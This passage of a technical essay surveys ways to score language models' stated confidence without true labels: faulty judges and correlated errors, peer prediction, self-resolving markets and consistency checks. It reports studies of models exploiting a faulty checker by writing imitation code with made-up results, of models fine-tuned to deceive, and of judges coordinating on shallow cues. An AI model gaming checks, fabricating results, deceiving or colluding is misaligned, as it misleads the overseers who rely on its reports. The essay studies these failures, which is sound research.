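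The researchers scored each person without using the outcomes and compared the result with the person's true average score. With the Brier score, the correlation was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets. For each of four other methods that score people against their peers, it was above 0.8 in at most six.

The scores were close to the true scores for good forecasters but too favorable for bad ones. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), a person with a true score of 1 received about 0.79 on average.

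Conditions were favourable in half of the datasets, the seven from the two forecasting projects. The majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions in these, so a random peer's answer was probably a good label. In the MIT datasets, the majority was right on only 58% to 76%. Nine datasets had a strong correlation, so at least two of them came from this harder group. But the test concerned people's average scores over dozens of questions, and did not check whether training on such scores would make anyone's probabilities calibrated.

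### Steps that depend on one another

Reasoning steps violate the first assumption in two ways. One is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if it updated the previous sum correctly. Using larger models did not reduce the effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not show it.

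*Contextual Drag*, less reassuringly, reports that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models by 10% to 20% across eight reasoning tasks, and that the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. A reasoning model may recover more easily from a wrong sum than from a wrong approach. For estimating error rates, a simple remedy is to take only one claim from each trace, though this requires as many traces as claims.

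The other violation is harder to fix, because a label's error rates vary with the kind of step. Suppose the label marks 90% of true claims as true, along with 30% of false claims on average but 50% of those in difficult proofs. A model that believes 0.6 about a claim in such a proof expects the label "true" with probability 0.74. If the correction still uses 30%, the model does best by reporting (0.74 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.73 instead of 0.6.

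A judge's error rates also depend on which model it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. A correction fitted to a weak model's traces would therefore be wrong for a strong model's traces.

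Re-measuring the judge's error rates with human labels introduces the humans' own errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that one can correct for these too, but only with known human error rates and a further assumption that the human's errors are independent of the judge's. Human errors are a real concern on hard mathematics, since the experts who labelled ProcessBench often disagreed.

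### A label whose error rates change during training

The single-strategy requirement is reasonable for a person answering 80 questions in an afternoon, but training changes what a model writes. This change does little harm as long as the label's errors are random. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, studies when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. The outcome depends on the sign of 1 − e₁ − e₀, which also appears in the surrogate rule. If this quantity is positive, the model can still learn the task.

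Real judges make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. This could happen even when the false-positive rate started very low.

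Correcting the score with e₀ fixed at its starting value would not have prevented this. Refitting e₀ during training would help only until the label accepted nearly everything, because no correction can recover information missing from the label.

The last assumption is that we know whether most claims are true. Most steps in most traces are correct, but the share of true claims depends on how we count the steps after a mistake. In the earlier 20-step trace, it was 95% under one labelling rule and 20% under another. A wrong assumption here would reverse the method, so that it scored the reporters' best judgments as their worst.

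### How often models make the same mistake

The estimates depend most on the assumption that errors are independent, and language models clearly violate it. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% in that test, below the best single model's 90.5%.

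For true-or-false labels, the more relevant figure is how often models fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

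All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so these figures may be worse than they would be for plain factual claims. But item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

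The correlation is even higher for stated probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. That range comes from other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that the success on human datasets may not apply to models.

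Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on fixed claims. If two judges pass false claims at rates a and b, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both pass is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With one readout of verdicts from the models' hidden states, choosing the second judge from another family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges passed fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another readout, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of this overlap comes from the first term, which depends only on the judges' accuracy.

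Gorbett and colleagues also tested a 1979 method that estimates judges' error rates from their agreement and likewise assumes independent errors. Two judges can't both pass more false claims than the better judge passes alone, so the better judge's estimated error rate should be an upper limit on their shared errors. The measured rate of shared errors exceeded this limit in 51 of 78 pairs of models for claims about film reviews, but in only 9 of 105 pairs for simple facts.

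### A bad label that looks good

A small change to the earlier example shows how this happens. The three judges still reject 10% of true claims and pass 30% of false ones, and 70% of the claims are still true. But on 40% of the false claims the judges now share a single verdict, and they judge the rest independently, so their errors on false claims have a correlation of 0.4. The three frequencies become 0.72, 0.619 and 0.551, and solving the same equations gives the third column of the table.

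| | Real value | Estimate with a correlation of 0.4 | Estimate with fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 70% | 76% | 79% |
| True claims missed | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| False claims passed | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |

The method counts much of the agreement on false claims as agreement on true ones, so the label looks twice as reliable as it is. When the errors are fully shared, it looks nearly perfect. Adding more claims would not help, because the equations don't describe this situation. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't reveal this kind of error, since agreement on a falsehood looks the same as agreement on the truth.

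When the correction uses the estimates for a correlation of 0.4, a model whose actual confidence in a claim is 0 scores best by reporting 0.20, a modest improvement on the 0.30 it would report without the correction. A model whose actual confidence is 0.5 scores best by reporting 0.60, the same as without the correction.

Knowing the label's true error rates would fix these numbers, but not if the trained model makes the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a group of claims of which 70% are true. The judge labels 90% of true claims as true, both overall and in this group. It also labels 30% of false claims as true overall, but 60% of those in this group, because whatever misled the model often misleads the judge too. The label is then "true" for 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of the group. Even with the correct overall rates, the surrogate rule gives the highest expected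 score to a report of (0.81 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.85, when the calibrated report is 0.7. Removing this error would require the judge's error rates on the claims to which the model gives 0.9, and anyone with enough true labels to measure those rates could instead count how many of the claims are true.

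## Scoring a model's claims against the reports of other models

The surrogate rule treats another model's verdict as a faulty label and estimates the score that the truth would have given. Peer prediction doesn't estimate that score. It rewards a reporter according to how its report relates to other reports, and the designer chooses the reward so that honesty earns the most as long as the others are honest too. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no reporter can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and nearly all the guarantees in this field are of that kind. Economists and computer scientists developed these rules for people, and researchers have since begun to apply them to language models.

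### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule rewards two reporters when they give the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same label. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but expects the partner to see just a lynx. Typing "lynx" earns a better reward, so the game fails to collect the more precise label.

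The same thing happens with true-or-false verdicts. Suppose that 80% of claims are true, and that each judge independently accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. A judge that rejects a claim should put the probability that it is true at 0.36, but the probability that another judge accepts it at 0.52. If the judge is scored only on agreement with the other judge, it can expect a higher score by reporting "true".

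Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a fix in 2005. The judge still gives only a verdict, and the designer converts it into a forecast of a peer's verdict. In the example, "true" becomes a 0.85 probability that the peer accepts the claim, and "false" becomes a 0.52 probability. A proper scoring rule then compares the forecast with the peer's actual verdict. The judge that rejected the claim has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 if it reports "false" and 0.36 if it reports "true".

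The designer has to know how common true claims are and how often judges err, which is a demanding requirement. The game also has dishonest equilibria. If every judge calls every claim true, each loses only 0.02 per claim, compared with an average of 0.15 when all are honest. In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, online workers played a simple version of the game many times and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on a fixed wage reported more truthfully. Lehmann points out that the repeated rounds made coordination easy, and that the experiment favoured the fixed wage because honesty took no effort.

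### Answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, doesn't require the designer to know anything about the judges. Each participant answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns

log(actual share of participants who gave it / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. A proper rule scores the predictions separately.

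With the same judges as before, those that accept a claim predict that 15% will reject it, and those that reject it predict 48%. If the claim is false, 70% of a large pool will reject it, but the predicted share is 33.7%, so "false" scores 0.73 and "true" scores −0.70. If the claim is true, "false" scores −0.50 and "true" scores 0.10. A judge that has rejected the claim therefore has an expected score of 0.28 for reporting "false" and −0.41 for reporting "true", even though it predicts that most of the pool will accept the claim.

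The original rule needs a very large pool of participants, although later versions work with two or three. Like the 2005 method, it has dishonest equilibria that score at least as well as the honest one. It is also harder to test than it looks. Most researchers who tried it assured people that honesty would score best, without explaining the rule. Lehmann finds that this assurance makes people more honest, but it would do so under any scoring rule.

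### Predicting a better estimate

Another fix replaces the single peer with a pooled estimate m, such as the average of everyone's reports, and scores the model's report q by the loss (q − m)². The model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the value it expects m to have. This equals its own belief only if it expects the pool to be right on average. A model that has found that 221 = 13 × 17 should give "221 is prime" a probability near 0, but if it expects m to be 0.7, its best report under this rule is 0.7.

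*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median. Forecasters might then ignore information they think the other group lacks, so the paper proposes using large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it.

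They tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for making forecasts close to those of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean error, so lower is better.

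| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Both scored groups did better than the control group. The two did about equally well on the main measure (p = 0.40), but people scored against outcomes did somewhat better on the secondary measure (p = 0.03).

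This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about peers who have no access to the truth, because the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, which gave participants a trustworthy target. The trial also isn't evidence about calibration, because the secondary measure takes the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome. This rewards people for putting all five percentiles close together, however uncertain they are.

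### Markets that settle on their own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each report against a later one whose author knows more. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier probabilities and state their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the final report is r, a participant who moved the probability from q₀ to q earns

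r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Moving the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.19 if the final report is 0.9 and -0.20 if it is 0.5. A model that has found that 13 is a factor of 221 can now raise its score by reporting this, provided later participants accept its report or find the factor themselves.

Reporters near the end could gain by exaggerating, because their exaggeration would influence the final report and the payment is higher when their report and the final one are both close to certain. The last k participants therefore get a flat fee. At least k reports follow each of the other participants, and the new information in those reports outweighs the effect of any exaggeration.

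Honest reporting is an equilibrium when k is large enough. The proof assumes that participants share a prior, so they agree beforehand on how likely every combination of evidence and outcome is. It also assumes that their pieces of evidence are independent given the truth and that each is informative to some minimum degree. If all participants report the same number, none of them improves on another's report, so they all earn zero.

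The experiments so far used simpler markets that paid out at the closing price. In one that Lehmann describes, these markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did, though many participants failed a test on the rules. In another, with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

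After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann doesn't recommend using any of them "yet" in science, policy or business. The evidence is thin, mainly because the rules are so complicated that participants rarely understand how their reports affect their pay. This lack of understanding matters less for a language model, since training can push it toward higher rewards even if it can't explain the rule. Collusion is still a problem for models, and no mechanism fully prevents it, because the payments depend only on the reports. If everyone swapped "true" and "false", the payments would be the same as for honest reports.

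### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several participant models answer the same question. In each round, one answer is the source and one is the target, and a separate model, the expert, predicts the target's text with and without having read the source. The source earns

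log P(target | source) − log P(target)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 without a source and 0.5 after reading an honest one. The honest source scores log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. A misleading source that lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 scores -0.69. Real answers run to hundreds of words and have tiny probabilities, but the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's total is the sum of its scores as a source over all targets and experts.

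The expert never has to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants. In principle, a logarithmic score for its own predictions could reward the expert for honesty too. The experiments left this score out because small experts seemed trustworthy enough without it.

The main theorem comes from earlier work by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu. If all participants and experts share a prior, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payment. An answer is honest here if the model privately believes it, even if it is false.

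Models trained on different data will hardly share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for models whose priors are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can change the log probability of another, L₀ limits how far two models' log probabilities for an answer can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With two possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and about 1,300 experts, whereas the training experiment had four participants and one expert.

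### Undoing deception with a tiny expert

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, and scored the answers using SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters, as the expert. They formed 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the opinions of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

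The experiment shows that peer scores can undo deception, which is easier than teaching a model something it doesn't know. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. Three of the four copies were also honest from the start, so the expert was mostly predicting honest targets.

Qiu and colleagues tested experts with 0.135 to 7 billion parameters on participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion, and measured how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. Surprisingly, the separation improved as the expert got smaller relative to the participants, and the method still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

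Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer alone and gains little from the source, while a weak expert has to rely on it, so an honest source helps a lot and a misleading one hurts a lot. That is plausible, but the expert's size doesn't fully explain the results. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question, one honestly and one deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 79% of questions with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion and 74% with 7 billion.

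Detecting deceptive answers is also different from detecting wrong ones. In another test, Qiu and colleagues correlated each method's scores with whether the answers were correct, using four participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
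| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers got slightly higher peer scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. But a normally distributed score that perfectly separated two equal groups would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with the outcome, and a yes-or-no outcome wouldn't make the correlation negative. They find much stronger correlations between average scores and average accuracy by subject, such as 0.80 in mathematics, though the correlation was −0.56 in general knowledge. These averages don't show which particular answer to trust.

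### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does without the separate expert. Three models respond in random order, each seeing the earlier responses, and the last response serves as the reference because the model that wrote it has seen the most. Each earlier response gets a score r, the amount by which it raises the log probability that its own model assigns to the last response. Training on the earlier response is then weighted by σ(−r/3), so a response with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27 and one with r = −3 gets 0.73.

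Five rounds of training raised the average accuracy of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. The training used no labels, and the gains were larger than ordinary self-training or majority voting could explain.

It is hard to see why the score would help, though. It is meant to change a model more when its response fits the final answer badly. But the loss is the standard one, which makes the model more likely to repeat its own response, so training most strongly reinforces the responses that did least to predict the final answer. The gains may come from something else, such as training on solutions that the models wrote after reading each other's work.

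### From whole answers to step confidences

Qiu and colleagues scored complete responses of 300 to 1,000 words, including the reasoning, and Feng and colleagues scored complete solutions. Neither group scored the probability attached to a step, so we can only infer what doing so would require.

Independent reasoning traces rarely contain the same claim, so someone would need to extract each claim and send it to the peers to judge, with its premises but without the original model's confidence. The expert would then predict a peer's verdict before and after seeing that confidence. If the expert saw the whole step instead, the score would depend mostly on the wording, since a number such as 0.9 is only a few tokens of text. A clear advantage over a plain Brier score is that trivial claims get no credit. The expert already expects every peer to accept "2 + 2 = 4", so a confidence of 0.99 adds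 no information.

A bigger problem is that the score doesn't depend on the scale of the confidences. Suppose a model says 0.6 whenever it should say 0.9, and 0.2 whenever it should say 0.5. An expert that has learned how peers usually respond after each number can predict them equally well from the wrong numbers or the right ones. The model gets the same score either way, so the score rewards discrimination but not calibration.

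Treating the model's stated confidence as its forecast of a peer's verdict would fix the scale, but it would bring back the distortion that the surrogate rule corrects. The model would then score best by reporting how likely a peer is to accept the claim instead of how likely the claim is to be true.

A self-resolving market comes closer to what is needed, because its reference report is meant to approach the truth. The participants could be different models that check a claim in turn, with the last ones getting tools and much more computation. If the claim is "221 is prime", a late participant could run a factoring program and make the reference almost perfect, but more computation might help very little with a claim about why a server crashed last night.

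### Coordinating on the wrong thing

Some scoring rules remove the reward for saying "true" to every claim. One, from 2016, gives two judges 1 point each for agreeing on a claim, then subtracts the rate at which their verdicts would match if each judged a different, unrelated claim. Suppose half of the claims are true and each judge is independently right 90% of the time. Honest judges agree on 82% of claims and would match on 50% of unrelated ones, so they score an average of 0.32 per claim. Judges that always say "true" match every time in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

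Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* why such repairs are not enough. Students who grade each other's essays can coordinate on an essay's length or number of spelling mistakes without reading it. In the example, judges could say "true" whenever a claim has an even number of letters. They would always agree on the same claim and match on half of the unrelated claims, so they would score 0.50, more than honest judges do.

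Their theorems cover every rule that uses only the participants' reports and requires no knowledge of how those reports are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which honesty is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If careful judgment also takes effort, there are situations in which every participant would be better off coordinating on a signal that takes less effort to obtain, and the rule cannot distinguish reports based on that signal from reports based on careful judgment.

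If training rewards several language models for predicting each other's verdicts, those verdicts could drift toward anything the models all see in the text, such as a confident tone, even if no model plans it. One defence is to keep the peers fixed and train only the model whose claims they judge. The peers then can't drift, but the trained model will learn to predict their mistakes along with their good judgments.

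Another defence is to include some participants that are known to be careful. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who win a prize only if they all submit the same number. They could all submit zero without doing any research. But if the others know that one forecaster always does the research, they can win only by doing it too. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest placing k trusted participants at the end of the market. Their payment rule makes a shared cue less profitable, since only the first participant to use it improves on the previous report.

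### Copies of one model

Further copies of the model being scored are the easiest peers to get, but also the most likely to share its mistakes. Suppose every copy misreads 2/5 as 3/5 in the fraction problem. Reading one wrong solution might raise the expert's probability for the next from 0.1 to 0.8, which earns the source log 8, or 2.08 points. A correct solution would probably lower that probability and lose points. The equilibrium theorem doesn't help here because no copy is lying.

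Copies also undermine the argument for large groups. The 0.5% chance that 50 people all miss an article depends on their searching independently. If 50 copies either all find it or all miss it, the chance that they all miss it is 90%, the same as for one copy.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method just rewards similarity to the majority. In one test they used participants from different model families, and in another they used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Small experts were still the best at separating honest participants from deceptive ones. But in a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half of the copies were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, results became mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive. All of these tests use models that deceive on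 purpose, but the mistakes that matter most for calibration are sincere. Using peers from different families should help with sincere mistakes, though different families share many errors.

### Would spot checks do better?

Gao and colleagues also compare peer prediction with a much simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator checks a random share p of the reports and pays for accuracy on those. All other reports earn a fixed amount, whatever they say. Careful work then pays whenever

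p × (extra reward for careful work when checked) > cost of the effort

Suppose the judges from the coordination example, who are right 90% of the time, lose 0.04 of reward for each claim they judge carefully. If the check uses the same kind of reward and the evaluator is always right, a careful judge earns 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 on a checked claim, and a judge that counts letters earns 0. Checking 10% of the claims is therefore enough.

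If peer prediction replaces the fixed reward on unchecked claims, counting letters earns 0.50 on these claims and honesty earns 0.32. The checks then have to make up for this difference as well as the effort of honesty. Peer prediction therefore makes the checks less effective, and honesty becomes better for the group only when p reaches 38%.

Gao and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the lazy equilibrium exists and gives a higher reward than honesty when there are no checks and effort is ignored. Under mild conditions, their result covers every rule of this kind that they knew of in 2016. Spot checks also give a stronger guarantee, because they make honesty the best strategy whatever the other participants do. Lehmann agrees that scoring against the truth is better wherever possible, even if checks are unlikely.

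The result concerns guarantees and assumes that participants will find the arrangement that pays them most. Models that start out honest may stay honest under a peer score, as Llama did in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. The proof counts only the checks needed to make honesty worthwhile, and a model may need many more to learn from. If people can check 200 claims out of a million, peer scores provide some signal on the other 999,800, and the 200 checked claims can be used to test whether that signal is reliable. On claims that nobody can ever check, the fixed payment gives a model no reason to prefer one confidence level to another.

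## Testing and training confidence by its consistency

Suppose a model gives "221 is prime" a probability of 0.7 and "221 is not prime" a probability of 0.5. The two should add up to 1, so at least one of them is wrong, and we can see this without factoring 221. Such checks need no labels and no peers, only several probabilities from the same model. The main ones are:

- *Negation.* The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.
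- *Conjunction.* If "the cache is causing the crash" has a probability of 0.6, then "the cache is causing the crash and clearing it will help" can't have 0.7.
- *Exclusive claims.* If an equation has exactly one root, "the root is 3" and "the root is 5" can't both have 0.6.
- *Paraphrase.* "221 is prime" and "221 has exactly two divisors" should have the same probability.
- *No predictable drift.* A model shouldn't be able to forecast the direction in which its own probability will move as it reasons.

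The link between the claims has to be obvious, because a model that hasn't yet worked out that two claims are equivalent can reasonably give them different probabilities.

Repairing a violation can improve the probabilities even when nobody knows which claim is true. The closest pair to 0.7 and 0.5 that adds up to 1 is 0.6 and 0.4. If 221 were prime, this change would lower the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32. Since 221 isn't prime, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The gain is 0.02 either way, but the false claim that 221 is prime still has a probability of 0.6, which is far too high.

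### Predictable drift

In the earlier example of 221, ruling out 3 as a factor raised the probability of "prime" from 0.415 to 0.620. But 134 of the 400 numbers the first probability applies to are divisible by 3, and for those the same test lowers the probability to 0.007 (not 0, because 3 itself is prime). Averaged over all 400 numbers, the probability after the test is still 0.415.

This is the martingale property. If b is a reasoner's probability now and b′ is its probability later, then for every value p,

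average of (b′ − b) when b = p is 0

A reasoner whose confidence is 0.6 but who expects it to rise to 0.7 on average should already be at 0.7. Prefix success has the same property. If half of the possible next steps lead to a success rate of 0.9 and half to 0.5, the rate before the step is 0.7.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for drift by fitting a straight line across many questions:

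b′ − b = M × b + constant

The slope M is the score. If M is 0.1, confidence in a claim that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more on average than confidence in a claim that starts at 0.2. The researchers call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because the model tends to move further toward the side it already favoured.

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum whose users invite counterarguments, and on decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts gave 54 combinations, and 51 had a positive score. The average per step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Oddly, all three negative scores came from paper decisions made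 under a prompt to stick to the initial view.

You can't tell from a positive score whether the early or the late probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model moves from 0.6 to 0.8 on claims that are true 80% of the time, and from 0.4 to 0.2 on claims that are true 20% of the time. Its score is positive even though its reasoning has corrected early probabilities that were too close to 0.5. In forecasting, entrenchment is the more likely explanation, because scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. He et al. found no such link for paper decisions.

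A score near zero doesn't prove that a model's confidence is consistent. A model that adds 0.05 to every probability has a slope of zero, so the constant needs checking too. Random errors in the judge's ratings also push the slope down, because if the judge rates the early belief too high, the change after it looks too small.

### 10% and 70% against 50%

Comparing two models can reveal more than testing one alone. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak but calibrated model to correct a strong but miscalibrated one. In the paper's example, both models estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The strong model estimates 10% for half of the cases (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B). The weak model estimates 50% every time.

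If the strong model is calibrated, 40% of all the investments will double, but if the weak model is calibrated, 50% will. They can't both be calibrated, and we can tell this without knowing how any of the investments turned out.

A trader could profit from this contradiction using a share that pays $1 if the investment doubles. The trader buys the share from the strong model at its stated probability and sells it to the weak model for 50 cents. This earns 40 cents in group A and loses 20 cents in group B, whatever the investments do. The average profit is 10 cents, minus the tiny margin that makes each model willing to trade.

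The trader must offer the weak model the same deal in every case. Otherwise the trader could profit even from two calibrated models, by using the strong model's extra information to pick trades. With the same deal throughout, if the strong model gave 20% and 80%, the trader would gain 30 cents in group A, lose 30 cents in group B and make nothing overall.

Those are also the corrected probabilities. To agree with the weak model, the probabilities for the two equal groups must add up to 100%. The closest such pair to 10% and 70%, by squared distance, is 20% and 80%. The table shows the effect for three possible sets of real frequencies. Excess loss is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the real frequency.

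| Real frequencies in A and B | Excess loss at 10% and 70% | Excess loss at 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The loss falls by 0.01 in every row, although only the first row ends up calibrated. In the second row, the correction moves group B's probability away from the real frequency, but the improvement in group A outweighs this.

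Kong and colleagues prove a general version. They call two models mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. When no such pattern exists, their method finds the smallest change to the strong model that makes the two mutually calibrated. If the weak model is calibrated, this change lowers the strong model's expected loss by at least the size of the change, measured in a way that suits the scoring rule. This holds for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and other smooth proper rules. When the models are already mutually calibrated, no change can guarantee an improvement.

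The guarantee depends on the weak model's accuracy. If only 40% of the investments double and the strong model was already right, the correction raises the loss by 0.01. In this example, the correction helps whenever the true overall frequency is above 45%, because the weak model is then closer to it than the strong model's average is. Kong and colleagues also extend the theorem to imperfect references, where the gain has to outweigh the errors introduced by the reference.

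Some miscalibration causes no contradiction. Suppose the strong model assigns probabilities of 10% and 90% to two equally large groups of claims, when the real frequencies are 40% and 60%. Its average is 50%, the same as the weak model's constant 50%, so comparing the two averages doesn't reveal the overconfidence. It could be detected with a reference that distinguished between the groups.

### Base models as references

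A base model has learned only to predict text. Further training to follow instructions usually makes it more accurate but less calibrated, so Kong and colleagues used each base model to correct the calibration of its fine-tuned version. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Redux (many academic subjects) and CommonsenseQA. They took the confidences from the models' token probabilities. The table gives the ECE.

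| Model and questions | Base | Fine-tuned | Corrected without labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.033 | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.018 | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.035 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.163 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.060 | 0.139 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.034 | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
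| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.139 | 0.168 | 0.030 | 0.074 |

The correction reduced the ECE in all six cases and the Brier score by 8% to 18%, without lowering accuracy. It beat temperature scaling, which uses labels, on CommonsenseQA but not on MMLU-Redux, where Llama stayed badly calibrated. The method also worked for Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the base model was poorly calibrated. That result is encouraging, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

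These results concern answers to multiple-choice questions. To apply the method to reasoning steps, a researcher would ask both models about the same large set of claims that a stronger model wrote during a long argument. The base model would have to be reasonably calibrated on those claims, and good calibration on exam questions is only weak evidence that it would be. Kong and colleagues knew their references were good because they had the answer key.

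### Training on consistency

Contrast-consistent search turned the negation rule into a training method. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They answered each question with both "Yes" and "No" and trained a probe on the model's hidden states to give each version a probability, p⁺ and p⁻. The probe's loss for a pair is

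(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

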